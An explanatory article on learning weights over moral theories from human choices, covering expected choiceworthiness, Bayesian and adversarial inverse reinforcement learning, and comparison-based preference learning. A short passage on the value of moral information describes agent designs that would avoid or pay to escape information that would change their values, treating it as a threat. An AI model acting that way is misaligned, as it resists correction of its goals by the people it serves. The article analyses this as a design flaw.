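# Learning credences over moral theories from human feedback and choice data

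## Moral theories as reward functions and what a weight on them can mean

Learning credences over moral theories means estimating, from what people do or say they prefer, how much weight an artificial agent should give to each of several accounts of right and wrong. It combines the philosophical study of moral uncertainty, or how to act without knowing which moral theory is true, with machine learning methods for inferring people's goals from observed behaviour, pairwise comparisons and survey choices. The resulting agent assigns a number to each theory, say 0.6 to a theory concerned only with welfare and 0.4 to a theory of duties. This number can represent the degree of belief that the theory is true, the share of people who hold it, or how much it counts when traded off against the other theories. A method that estimates one of these does not generally estimate the others.

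### Acting on several theories at once

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory is right (van de Poel, 2025, *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*). *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who can spend £20 on a meal out or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She may know exactly what the nets would achieve without knowing how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. MacAskill and colleagues consider moral uncertainty normal, because ethics is difficult, well-read and reflective people disagree about it, and people are overconfident in almost every domain where psychologists can check them. For example, subjects who say they are 98% certain of something are wrong about 30% of the time.

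For purposes of calculation, a moral theory is a function that gives each available action a number, the action's choiceworthiness. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1 in a theory, and the credences over all candidate theories sum to 1. The rule that most work in this area starts from, maximising expected choiceworthiness, copies the way decision theorists treat uncertainty about facts. For each action, the agent multiplies every theory's score by its credence in that theory and adds up the products:

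W(a) = Σₜ C(t) × Wₜ(a)

Here C(t) is the credence in theory t and Wₜ(a) is the choiceworthiness of action a under t. The agent takes the action with the highest total.

Suppose an agent can help two strangers only by breaking a promise. Action A is to break the promise and help them, and action B is to keep it. Theory U, a simple utilitarian theory, scores actions by the number of people helped, so A scores 2 and B scores 0. Under theory D, a simple deontological theory (one that judges actions by duties and rules), A scores 0 and B scores 1. Weighted by equal credence in each theory, the scores total 1.0 for A and 0.5 for B. If p is the credence in U, the totals are 2p for A and 1 − p for B, so A has the higher total when p is above one third.

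MacAskill and colleagues reject the rule that an agent should follow the theory it finds most likely, partly because the rule ignores how much is at stake under each theory. With credence 0.4 in U and 0.6 in D, an agent following this favourite-theory rule keeps the promise, although breaking it has the higher expected choiceworthiness, 0.8 to 0.6. Their other objection matters for learning the weights. Someone with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a rival might discover that her utilitarianism was two slightly different versions, and give each 30%. The rival is now her favourite and her decision flips, although nothing of substance has changed. A credence-weighted sum avoids this problem, since two versions at 0.3 that score the options alike contribute exactly what one did at 0.6.

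The sum also depends on the scale of each theory's scores. The crossing point of one third comes from the scores 2 and 1. If D's scores are multiplied by ten, D still ranks A and B the same way, but A has the higher total only if the credence in U is above five sixths. For this reason MacAskill and colleagues defend the rule only where differences in choiceworthiness are meaningful within each theory and comparable between theories. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) works through a case in which the comparison goes wrong. A firefighting robot can enter a room on the left or a room on the right. Under a utilitarian theory with credence 0.99, the left room scores −1 and the right room −2; under a deontological theory with credence 0.01, they score −10,000 and −1,000. The totals are −100.99 and −11.98, so the robot goes right, even though the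 theory with credence 0.99 favours the left. Estimating the credences more precisely would not help, because a learned weight of 0.01 has a definite effect on behaviour only once somebody has fixed the scale of the scores it multiplies.

### Theories as rewards for a learning agent

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state of its environment, takes an action and arrives in a new state. A reward function assigns a number to each transition, and the goal is to find a policy, a rule for choosing an action in every state, that collects as much reward as possible over time. Ordinarily the designer supplies a single reward function.

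Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, replaced that single function with several. Each theory i has a choiceworthiness function Wᵢ(s, a, s′), which scores taking action a in state s and ending in state s′, and so a moral theory becomes a moral reward function that an agent can maximise. Expected choiceworthiness then takes the form of an ordinary reward:

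R(s, a, s′) = Σᵢ Cᵢ × Wᵢ(s, a, s′)

Philosophers usually apply moral theories to whole options, which are close to complete ways the world might go. A reinforcement learning agent instead takes small steps, whose moral importance may lie in what they make possible later. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore also define, for each theory, the expected total future choiceworthiness of an action, assuming the agent then follows its compromise policy rather than the policy that theory alone would recommend.

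They doubt that theories as different as utilitarianism and deontology share a scale, so they tested two ways of combining them without one. In Nash voting, a separate learning program for each theory casts votes for or against actions from a limited budget, and the theory's credence scales its votes. In variance voting, the designer rescales each theory's scores by their typical spread and then applies the credences. If the promise dilemma is the only situation the agent ever meets, this rescaling gives U and D equal spreads, and the agent switches at a credence in U of one half instead of one third.

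The tests used small grid worlds built on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless someone diverts it or blocks its path. In one version the agent could push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing and let it hit a larger number X. For these actions, in that order, the utilitarian scores were −1, −2 and −X, and the deontological scores were −4, −1 and 0. With X at 5, a credence-weighted sum of the scores favors the compromise of diverting the trolley for any credence in utilitarianism between 0.25 and 0.75. Nash voting almost never chose this compromise, because the theory with the higher credence entirely determined the outcome. Variance voting did choose it, but Ecoffet and Lehman found a problem when they added a "doomsday" action that neither theory would ever recommend to a simpler trolley case. The action's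 terrible utilitarian score widened the spread of the utilitarian scores, which reduced that theory's influence on the remaining options. In many situations, this changed the outcome from diverting the trolley to doing nothing.

In all these experiments the credences were inputs. Ecoffet and Lehman assume that they are "set and fixed", based on either the designer's own beliefs or a survey of stakeholders. They train agents across a wide range of credences, so a designer can change the credences later without retraining. They also describe an agent that revises its own credences from experience as an ambitious direction for research. Their framework could therefore use learned credences, but it doesn't specify how to learn them.

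### Belief, head count or trade-off

Ecoffet and Lehman suggest two sources for credences, a designer's beliefs and a survey, which supply different quantities. They define a credence as the degree of belief that an agent or its designer has in a theory, so a credence of 0.6 in U means a 60% chance that U is the correct theory. Methods that learn from behaviour usually estimate the probability that U is the theory some observed person follows. The two probabilities can differ, since an observer could be nearly certain that a neighbour is a utilitarian and still think utilitarianism false. Whether human choices are evidence about morality at all is a separate question.

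A survey of stakeholders gives the share of a population that holds each theory. Szabo and colleagues define credence as the extent to which a society advocates a theory, and class shares estimated from survey choices can also serve as credences in this sense. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) uses credences to represent the proportions of people who endorse each theory, and adds in a footnote that they may also express one individual's relative confidence. The weighted sum is calculated the same way under either interpretation, but a society split 60 to 40 between two theories may contain nobody who is uncertain which one is right.

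A weight can also describe how one person trades off her own values. If someone cares about both welfare and promises, and weights the scores of U at 0.6 and those of D at 0.4, she has a single settled view with two components. The weights then represent neither her uncertainty about which theory is right nor a division of opinion among the public.

*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of aggregation that match these readings fairly well. Value aggregation combines the considerations that bear on an option into an overall value, from one evaluative standpoint. Uncertainty aggregation averages over the contexts the agent might be in and over rival standpoints, weighting each by its probability. Social aggregation turns the differing judgements of several people into a collective choice. The paper's running example is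 a content moderation system that must decide whether to remove a post containing the war photograph "Napalm Girl". Weighing the dignity of the child in the picture against the photograph's historical importance is value aggregation. The designers need uncertainty aggregation if they do not know whether a theory that puts harm first or one that puts free expression first is right, and want the system to hedge. Consulting users who disagree requires social aggregation.

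Trade-off weights correspond to value aggregation, probabilities to uncertainty aggregation, and population shares, more loosely, to social aggregation. The last match is loose because Baum and Slavkovik's formal version of social aggregation takes people's rankings of the options and returns the chosen ones, with no scores to multiply by a share. Their main argument still applies to shares. Developers who use social aggregation, often to avoid taking sides in ethics, still rely on somebody's moral decisions about whose judgements count, how to measure them and which procedure combines them. An engineer who enters a 60% share into the formula as a credence of 0.6 has taken the moral position that theories deserve influence in proportion to their following. That position has defenders, but it needs an argument beyond the survey that produced the 60%.

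### How the readings come apart as data accumulate

Learning any of these weights from choices requires a model of how values lead to choices. People are not perfectly consistent, so the usual model is probabilistic. Under the logit choice rule, which machine learning researchers also know as Boltzmann rationality, the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A) = exp(β W(A)) / [exp(β W(A)) + exp(β W(B))]

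where W is the score that the person's own values give each action and β, the choice consistency parameter, says how reliably the person picks the higher-scoring one. At β = 0 the person chooses at random. As β grows, the probability of picking the better option approaches 1. With two options only the difference in scores matters, and a small difference produces more wavering than a large one. At β = 1, a person who follows U in the promise example breaks the promise with probability 0.88, since A leads by 2. A person who follows D, for whom B leads by 1, breaks it with probability 0.27. Somebody who gives U and D equal trade-off weights sees A ahead by 1.0 to 0.5 and breaks the promise with probability 0.62.

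Suppose an analyst records 100 choices in this dilemma, 62 for A and 38 for B, and takes β to be 1. The analyst's reported weight on U depends on what they assume about where the choices came from.

| Assumption | Quantity | Estimate for U from 100 choices | Limit if the rate stays at 62% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person made all the choices and follows either U or D | Probability that the person follows U | 0.99 (starting from 0.5) | 1 |
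| A hundred people chose once each, and each follows either U or D | Share of people who follow U | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| One person made all the choices and weighs U against D | Trade-off weight on U | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The figure of 0.99 comes from Bayes' rule. Each choice of A is 0.88/0.27, or about 3.3, times as probable under U as under D, and each choice of B is about 6.1 times as probable under D as under U. Combining these ratios over 62 choices of A and 38 of B gives odds of roughly 100 to 1 for U. After a thousand choices in the same proportion, the odds are about 10^20 to 1, even though the person choosing may care about welfare and promises equally.

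A slight difference in how someone balances two values can also change which theory comes out nearly certain. If the person had chosen A 58 times instead of 62, which corresponds to a trade-off weight of about 0.44, the same calculation would put the probability of U at about 0.0006. Starting from different initial credences would only delay this result.

Statisticians know the effect from Bayesian model averaging, which weights several models by their posterior probabilities, meaning their probabilities given the data. Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, explains that this method assumes exactly one model generated all the data, and that the weights express only a temporary inability to tell which. He illustrates this with three overlapping circles, where a point belongs to a class if it lies inside at least two of them. An equal vote among the circles classifies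 every point correctly, but model averaging shifts its weight onto one circle as data come in, so it becomes less accurate with more data. Minka adds that a model with an error rate of 19.99% will eventually take all the weight from one with an error rate of 20%. Waxman, Llorente and Djurić (2025), in *Bayesian Ensembling*, state the general result that with unlimited data the weights concentrate on the single model closest to the process that produced the data, and that if none of the models is true, the resulting predictions can be arbitrarily poor compared with those from another set of weights.

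When the assumption holds and the observed person follows only U, the learner's probability for U should climb towards 1. The problem arises when a designer wants a lasting division of influence between theories but takes it from a calculation in which the division is only a step towards settling on one theory. An agent could then start with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 and, after enough observations of a person with mixed values, act on one theory alone.

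Minka's remedy is to apply Bayesian inference to combinations of theories, asking which combination produced the choices instead of which single theory did. The posterior still concentrates, but on a combination. Stacking, a related technique, chooses the weights that make the combined predictions fit best. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) contrasts the optimal mixture that stacking reaches in the limit with the single model that Bayesian averaging selects. *Bayesian hierarchical stacking* (2021) loosely describes averaging as computing the probability that a model is true, assuming one of them is, and stacking as computing the probability that it is the best.

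When a method combines theories, the resulting weight depends on what it combines. Stacking mixes the theories' predictions. On the 62 choices it would return 0.57, the same figure as for a population of pure followers, because both calculations treat each choice as coming wholly from U or wholly from D. A trade-off weight mixes the theories' scores before anyone chooses, and gives 0.50. Such differences in weight can change what an agent does. Suppose the agent next faces a graver promise, which D scores at 3, while helping the strangers still scores 2 under U. Breaking the promise now requires a weight on U above 0.6. Among agents that learned from the same hundred choices, one using 0.99 would break the promise, while those using 0.57 or 0.50 would keep it.

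An estimate that settles at 0.50 does not establish that an agent is morally uncertain. An agent split evenly between U and D gives breaking the original promise 1.0 and keeping it 0.5, and so does an agent certain of a composite theory, M, whose scores are half of U's plus half of D's. Both break the promise, but they should respond differently to an offer of more information. If the divided agent could find out which theory is correct before acting, it would break the promise if U were correct, for a choiceworthiness of 2, and keep it if D were, for a choiceworthiness of 1. That averages 1.5, against 1.0 for acting at once, so the information is worth 0.5 to it. The information is worth nothing to the agent certain of M, which regards the question as closed. MacAskill and colleagues devote a chapter to this quantity, the value of moral information.

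The composite theory also cannot simply replace credences divided between theories. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Susan, a doctor evenly divided over whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Two of her options are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while a third is slightly wrong on both. They hold that the third option is appropriate, although Susan is certain that it is wrong. One could describe her as accepting a theory that hedges between the two views, but they ask why she should accept a theory she knows to be false. Ecoffet and Lehman draw the same distinction in reinforcement learning. Multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains agents on several rewards at once, treats each reward as a real objective to trade off against the rest, whereas credences suggest that only one of the moral reward functions may be true.

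## Updating credences from observed behaviour

An observer who knows that a person follows one of several moral theories can get evidence about which one by watching what the person does. The observer starts with a credence in each theory and shifts credence towards the theories under which the observed actions were more likely. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) similarly infers the reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Bayesian IRL returns a posterior, a probability distribution over reward functions given the data, instead of a single best guess. If each candidate reward function represents a moral theory, the posterior probabilities are credences about which theory the observed person follows.

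### Two theories and a few choices

In the promise dilemma, with the choice consistency parameter β at 1, a follower of U breaks the promise (A) instead of keeping it (B) with probability 0.881, and a follower of D does so with probability 0.269. After seeing A, the observer applies Bayes' rule:

C(U | A) = C(U) × P(A | U) / [C(U) × P(A | U) + C(D) × P(A | D)]

Starting from equal credences, one choice of A raises the credence in U to 0.4405 / (0.4405 + 0.1345) = 0.766, and a second raises it to 0.915. If the second choice is B instead, the credence drops to 0.348, below its starting value, even though the person chose each action once.

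B is stronger evidence than A because the two actions differ by 2 under U but only by 1 under D. A follower of U therefore seldom keeps the promise by mistake (probability 0.119), while a follower of D breaks it by mistake fairly often (0.269). From equal credences, a single B would lower the credence in U to 0.140.

The scale of each theory's scores therefore affects what the observer learns, as well as what an agent later does with the result. If an engineer multiplies D's scores by ten, the observer expects followers of D to almost never break the promise, and observing A once raises the credence in U to 0.99995. The change amounts to assuming that followers of D are ten times as consistent.

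### Sequences of actions

Most behaviour consists of sequences of actions, and an action that achieves nothing in itself may matter for what it makes possible later. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007) therefore judges each action by its optimal action value, Q*(s, a, R). This is the total reward a person can expect from taking action a in state s and then acting as well as possible according to reward function R. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of rewards that come later.

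The calculation begins with a prior, P(R), the observer's beliefs before seeing any behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when the observer knows nothing, a prior centred on zero when most states probably matter little, and a prior with peaks at both extremes when a few goal states probably carry most of the reward. For a short list of moral theories, the prior is the initial credence in each.

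Next comes the likelihood, the probability of the observed actions under each candidate reward. It has the same form as the logit rule, with optimal action values in place of immediate scores:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q*(s, a, R)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q*(s, a′, R))

The observer multiplies these probabilities over all the recorded steps. This is legitimate if the person is pursuing reward throughout, not exploring, and follows the same policy from beginning to end. Multiplying the likelihood by the prior and dividing by a normalising constant gives the posterior:

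P(R | data) = P(data | R) × P(R) / P(data)

Most of the computation goes into the action values. Suppose that breaking the promise would also let the person help two more strangers tomorrow, when no promise is at stake, and that γ is 0.9. Under U, action A is now worth 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8, and a follower of U takes it with probability 0.978 instead of 0.881. To calculate the 3.8, the observer has to work out what a follower of U would do tomorrow. In an environment with many states and uncertain outcomes, this means solving a complete planning problem to find the best policy under U's reward function.

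With two theories, the observer has only two planning problems to solve. After solving them once and storing the action values, the observer can update on any number of observations by multiplication. Ramachandran and Amir had a harder task because they let the reward of every state vary freely. This gives infinitely many candidate reward functions, each with its own planning problem, and no convenient formula for the posterior.

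They dealt with this by sampling. A Markov chain Monte Carlo method takes a random walk through the space of reward functions that visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Their version, PolicyWalk, starts at a random point on a grid of reward functions and repeatedly picks a neighbouring point at random. If the neighbour has a higher posterior probability, the walk moves there. If it has a lower one, the walk moves there with a probability equal to the ratio of the two. For example, if the neighbour is a third as probable as the current point, the walk moves there one time in three. The normalising constant, which is hard to compute, cancels out of this ratio. The average of the visited points estimates the mean of the posterior.

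PolicyWalk saves some planning by tracking the best policy for the current point and revising it only when the next point makes a different action better. Ramachandran and Amir tested it on random environments with 10 to 1,000 states, using the behaviour of two kinds of simulated agent. It recovered the true rewards more accurately than an earlier, non-Bayesian IRL algorithm and produced better policies.

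### Cutting the cost of planning

Even with this shortcut, PolicyWalk slows down sharply as the environment grows. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reversed the order of the calculation. Their method, ValueWalk, proposes a set of optimal action values and works out which rewards would produce them:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) × maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

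In the two-day promise example, an action value of 3.8 for A and a best value of 2 for tomorrow imply a reward of 3.8 − 0.9 × 2 = 2. The sampler doesn't need to search for the best policy, because the proposed action values already determine it. The prior still applies to rewards, so the sampler corrects for the change of variables. The calculation is also smooth enough to allow Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the slope of the posterior to propose distant but still plausible points.

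Bajgar and colleagues compared running times on small grid worlds. The middle row shows PolicyWalk with the same improved sampling technique added.

| Seconds per effective sample | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.0 | 246 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.2 | 18 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

At 144 states, ValueWalk is about 320 times as fast as the original method. Bajgar and colleagues also compared the two methods' posteriors on the smallest grid and found that they matched. But ValueWalk is still slow on harder problems. Training on three standard control tasks took 2 to 19 hours, compared with one to five minutes for AVRIL, an approximate method from 2021.

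AVRIL is fast partly because it keeps a single estimate of the action values, but this also makes its posterior over rewards too narrow. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to get the speed without the overconfidence. Their method, QVIRL, trains a neural network to output a mean, a spread and a set of correlations for the action values, so that the resulting distribution approximates the posterior. They tested it on 100 random grids of 64 states, with five demonstrations of five steps on each. QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90% of states, compared with 89% for ValueWalk and only 52% for AVRIL. Using AVRIL's probabilities as credences would therefore make an agent far more confident than the observed behaviour justified.

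QVIRL also learned to play the Atari games Pong and Space Invaders from demonstrations recorded as raw pixels. The method is useful when the candidate rewards have many unknown parameters, for example when an observer knows that someone cares about welfare but not whose welfare or how much. It isn't needed for a short list of fully specified theories.

### Theories or trade-off weights

A common approach is to treat the reward as a weighted sum of known features and infer the weights. This is a compromise between using a short list of theories and fitting a separate number for each state. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024) set up their robots' learning problem this way in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If the features are the scores of moral theories, the inferred weights are trade-off weights.

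For the promise dilemma, let w be the weight the person puts on U and 1 − w the weight on D. Breaking the promise then scores 2w and keeping it scores 1 − w, so at β = 1

P(A | w) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(3w − 1))]

With a uniform prior on w between 0 and 1, the same observations lead to quite different numbers:

| Observed choices | Credence that the person follows U, if she follows U or D | Mean of the posterior for w, if she weighs U against D |
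|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| A | 0.766 | 0.589 |
| A, A | 0.915 | 0.659 |
| B | 0.140 | 0.364 |
| A, B | 0.348 | 0.451 |

The credence moves further because the two-theory model excludes anyone whose views fall between the two theories. In a model that allows moderate weights, those weights explain A reasonably well, so observing A once does little to rule them out.

A single observation can make agents built on the two models act differently. Breaking the graver promise requires a weight on U above 0.6. After observing A once, an agent that uses the credence of 0.766 breaks the promise, while an agent that uses the mean weight of 0.589 keeps it.

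The continuous version also requires the observer to plan again for each candidate weight, unless it uses a method such as ValueWalk that avoids planning. The reward is linear in w, but the best policy can change as w changes, so the observer cannot obtain the optimal action values for a 50–50 balance by averaging those for U and D.

### What the posterior mean is for

Ramachandran and Amir proved that an agent with a posterior over reward functions should choose the policy that is best for the mean reward. A policy's value is the sum of the states' rewards, each multiplied by how often the policy will visit that state, with later visits discounted. For a fixed policy, these visit counts depend only on the environment, so the value is linear in the reward function. Averaging the policy's value over the posterior therefore gives the same result as computing its value under the mean reward.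 The policy with the highest value under the mean reward also has the smallest expected loss compared with what the agent could have achieved if it had known the true reward.

With two moral theories, the mean reward is C(U) × U + C(D) × D, the same credence-weighted sum as in expected choiceworthiness. After one observed A, the mean reward is 1.532 for breaking the original promise and 0.234 for keeping it. After an A and a B, the values are 0.696 and 0.652, so the agent still breaks the promise, but by a much smaller margin.

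The same result allows an engineer to keep only the mean reward and discard the rest of the posterior. An agent trained on the mean reward behaves exactly like an agent that is certain of a composite theory with those scores, so it places no value on learning more. Discarding the rest is therefore a mistake unless the agent must settle on a policy before it learns anything else about the reward.

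Suppose that after seeing one A, the agent can ask the person which theory she follows and will get a truthful answer. Its goal is to act by her theory. How much it values asking depends on how its designer handled the uncertainty.

| Design | Value of asking |
|---|---|
| The agent maximises the mean reward and treats it as fixed | 0 |
| The agent foresees that the answer will change its weights, but judges its later actions by its present weights | −0.30 |
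| The agent treats the person's theory as an unknown fact and expects to act on the answer | +0.23 |

The third figure is correct. The person follows D with probability 0.234, and in that case the answer prevents a mistake that would carry a loss of 1. The second design is the most troubling, because the agent would give up some value to avoid learning the answer. It expects that if the answer is D it will keep the promise, which scores 0.234 under its present weights instead of 1.532, so it sees the answer as a threat to its current aims.

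### The ethical utility function as a hidden state

Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, designed an agent of the third kind in response to an earlier proposal. In that proposal, an agent maximises a "meta-utility", the sum of the possible ethical utility functions, each weighted by the current probability that it is the true one. Armstrong had already noticed that such an agent may avoid information it expects to change its weights. He also noticed that if a designer models the moral probabilities separately from the rest of the world, the agent can predict the answer to a moral question without already believing it.

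Abel and colleagues used a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of planning for an agent that cannot see the full state of its environment. The agent assigns probabilities to the possible states and updates them from what it observes. In their model, the hidden state includes the true ethical utility function. The objective therefore stays the same and only the agent's beliefs about it change, so the agent gains nothing by avoiding evidence. Any prediction about what it will observe is also a prediction about which utility function is true.

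The model was applied to two toy dilemmas. In one, Cake or Death, the agent does not know whether baking cakes or killing people is ethical. Baking scores 1 if cakes are ethical, killing scores 3 if death is, and everything else scores 0. At equal credences, killing has an expected score of 1.5 and baking 0.5, so an agent that had to act immediately and maximised expected score would kill. If it could first find out which is ethical, its expected score would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. In the proposed model, that gain of 0.5 over killing immediately gives the agent a reason to ask.

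This correct treatment of information takes a lot of computation. Abel and colleagues note that finding an optimal policy is intractable when the horizon is finite, and that no algorithm can do it in general when the horizon is infinite. They leave suitable approximations to future work.

They also leave open how the agent should connect its observations to the hidden utility function. One of their suggestions is Bayesian IRL, which would let the agent learn from demonstrations. An engineer who uses it assumes that the demonstrator acts, apart from some noise, on the *true* ethical utility function. Without this assumption, the observations would support only a belief about what the demonstrator values.

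Of the moral applications, this one comes closest to learning credences over moral theories, because the agent assigns probabilities to rival accounts of what is ethical. In Cake or Death, however, those accounts are two invented functions rather than utilitarianism and deontology. Abel and colleagues also describe MedEthEx, an older medical system that learned from example dilemmas how to rank a given list of duties, without assigning them probabilities.

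### Losses that the mean conceals

A mean reward also doesn't show how badly a policy might turn out. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2018) sampled reward functions from the posterior and calculated how much the robot's policy would lose under each one compared with the best policy for that function. Sorting these losses gives a value at risk, a level that the loss will stay below with, say, 95% probability.

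In the promise example, breaking the promise has a loss of 0 if the person follows U and 1 if she follows D. After two As, D still has a credence of 0.085, so the 95% value at risk is 1. A third A reduces D's credence to 0.028 and the value at risk to 0. Trinh and colleagues used this kind of bound to let a robot stop asking for demonstrations once it is confident enough that its loss is below a chosen threshold. With a 95% confidence requirement and a threshold of 0.5, for example, an agent in the promise dilemma would stop after the third A.

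In the paper's tests on a small grid with four features, the bounds came close to zero within five or six demonstrations, and the true loss was below the bound in almost every environment. The simulated demonstrators always chose optimally for some reward that the robot could represent. A person who weighs both values could also choose A three times in a row, and the robot would then assign high credence to a theory she does not hold.

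Some agents go further and choose the policy that does best in the bad cases. On the 64-state grids, Bajgar and colleagues compared policies that maximise the average return with policies that maximise the return in the worst 10% of cases, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 the optimal one. With ValueWalk's posterior, the cautious policy raised the return in the worst cases from 59.9 to 62.1 and lowered the average from 112.1 to 107.7. (Returns can exceed 100 because they are averaged over the posterior, not the true reward.) A cautious agent with credences over moral theories would similarly give up some expected choiceworthiness to avoid acts that are very bad according to a plausible theory. Improving the posterior would not settle whether it should, because that depends on the right attitude to moral risk.

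Whether an action breaks a promise depends on what the person said earlier, so a reward based only on the present state cannot capture this unless the state includes a record of the past. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, inferred rewards that depend on history. They represented these rewards as small machines that change state as events occur and give rewards accordingly. They saw no clear way to interpret an average of two machines with different structures, so they searched for the single most probable machine. In three grid worlds, agents trained on the inferred machine did at least as well as the noisy demonstrator. In the hardest, which involved fetching weak or strong coffee, the agents' average reward was 2.0, compared with 1.37 for the demonstrator.

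An agent that keeps only the most probable machine follows the favourite-theory rule and has the drawbacks that MacAskill and colleagues found in that rule. When the list of moral theories is short, the agent can avoid these drawbacks by running every theory's machine side by side and weighting their scores at each step.

### Altruism as a learned weight

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, inferred a morally significant quantity from behaviour, though again not a credence in a named moral theory. They assumed that each agent i in a group of n has an intrinsic reward rᵢ, which represents its own interests, and an altruism level λᵢ. What it actually pursues is

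Rᵢ = rᵢ + [λᵢ / (n − 1)] × Σₖ≠ᵢ rₖ

At λ = 0 the agent is selfish. At λ = 1 it gives the average interest of the others as much weight as its own, and at negative λ it wants them to do badly. λ is a trade-off weight, and an observer could be certain that someone's λ is 0.3 without any view about which moral theory she accepts.

λ is hard to infer because helpful behaviour has more than one explanation. A cook who hands a colleague an onion may care about the colleague or may just want the soup finished. Villin and Dimitrakakis proved that observing each agent in two different groups determines λ exactly, and the intrinsic rewards up to a constant, if the groups change the agent's situation in sufficiently different ways and everyone's behaviour is in equilibrium with everyone else's. A wrong value of λ might fit the agent's behaviour in one group, but it would then not fit the agent's behaviour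 in the other.

Their main method first infers which policies could have produced the recorded actions. It then looks for intrinsic rewards and altruism levels under which those policies would be nearly stable, meaning that each agent responds to the others almost as the logit rule predicts. They tested it on random three-player games with 512 states and simulated agents whose altruism levels were between −5 and 5. On a scale where random guessing has an error of 1, the error in the estimated altruism levels was 0.024 with data from four different groups and 0.352 with the same amount of data from one group.

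A second experiment used a simulated kitchen with three slightly antisocial chefs, two of whom worked each shift. Villin and Dimitrakakis inferred the chefs' intrinsic rewards, then replaced one chef with an AI partner whose altruism they could set to any level. With data from all three pairings, the partner affected its colleague's results almost exactly as an ideal partner with the same setting would have. With an existing method that did not separate altruism from intrinsic reward well, raising the partner's altruism did not help the colleague, and sometimes made the colleague worse off, because the partner acted on a wrong estimate of the colleague's rewards.

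All the demonstrators in these experiments were simulated agents. They followed the equilibrium model with some randomness, and the main method had to infer how much. Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that their measures of imperfect behaviour may not capture human irrationality. They also assume that agents know one another's interests and are equally altruistic towards everyone, although a person may be generous to friends and indifferent to strangers.

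## Learning trade-offs by asking for comparisons

An agent that only observes a person has to wait for situations in which her values conflict. If she is never in a position to help others by breaking a promise, her behaviour reveals little about how she weighs welfare against promises. An agent that can ask questions can instead show her two courses of action and ask which is better, choosing the pair so that her answer narrows down her trade-off weights.

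*MORAL* (Peschl et al., 2022) combines this kind of questioning with IRL in a method called Multi-Objective Reinforced Active Learning. The agent first learns a separate reward function from each of several demonstrators. It then asks one person to compare pairs of its own trajectories (the sequence of states and actions in an episode), estimates how she weighs the demonstrators' rewards against each other, and trains on the weighted sum. If one demonstrator follows theory U and another follows theory D, the agent learns a moral reward function for each theory, without anyone writing them by hand, and an estimate of how to balance them.

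### One reward function per demonstrator

The first stage uses adversarial IRL, which trains two neural networks against each other. One is an imitator, a policy π that tries to behave like the demonstrator. The other is a discriminator, which looks at single steps and estimates the probability that each came from the demonstrator and not the imitator. The discriminator has a particular form:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / [exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)]

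Here f is the reward function that the method learns. At each step the imitator receives a score of log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π. Suppose that in a one-step problem the demonstrator takes some action 80% of the time, and f has reached log 0.8 for that action. When the imitator takes the action with probability 0.2, D is 0.8 and the score is 1.39, so the imitator learns to take the action more often. When that probability reaches 0.8, D falls to 0.5 and the score to zero, because the discriminator can no longer distinguish the imitator from the demonstrator.

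Adversarial IRL models the demonstrator with the logit rule, applied to whole trajectories. In an environment without randomness, a trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Unlike Bayesian IRL, adversarial IRL returns a single reward function for each demonstrator rather than a posterior. The agent then treats these functions as correct and is uncertain only about the weights. This is a strong assumption. Peschl and colleagues found that performance dropped when they trained a new policy on a reward function learned this way, which suggests that the function is reliable mainly in the situations visited by the policy trained alongside it.

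### From answers to weights

In the second stage, the agent shows a person two trajectories, i and j, and asks which she prefers. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, gives the probability of each answer:

P(i ≻ j | w) = exp(w · r(i)) / [exp(w · r(i)) + exp(w · r(j))]

The vector r(i) lists the total reward that trajectory i earns from each learned reward function, and w lists the trade-off weights. The person's overall score for the trajectory is w · r(i), the sum of these totals, each multiplied by its weight. The formula is the logit choice rule with β set to 1.

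The agent then updates by Bayes' rule, multiplying its prior over weights by the probability of every answer so far. It estimates the posterior by Markov chain sampling, takes the mean weights, and trains its policy on the resulting reward for a while before asking the next question. Training on the mean reward gives the policy no incentive to learn more about the weights, so the questions come from a separate rule.

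As with observed behaviour, the scale of the rewards affects how far each answer moves the posterior. If one reward function produced totals in the thousands, a single surprising answer could eliminate most of the candidate weights. Peschl and colleagues therefore divide each reward function by the absolute value of the total that its own imitator collects:

f̄ᵢ(s, a) = fᵢ(s, a) / |J(πᵢ)|

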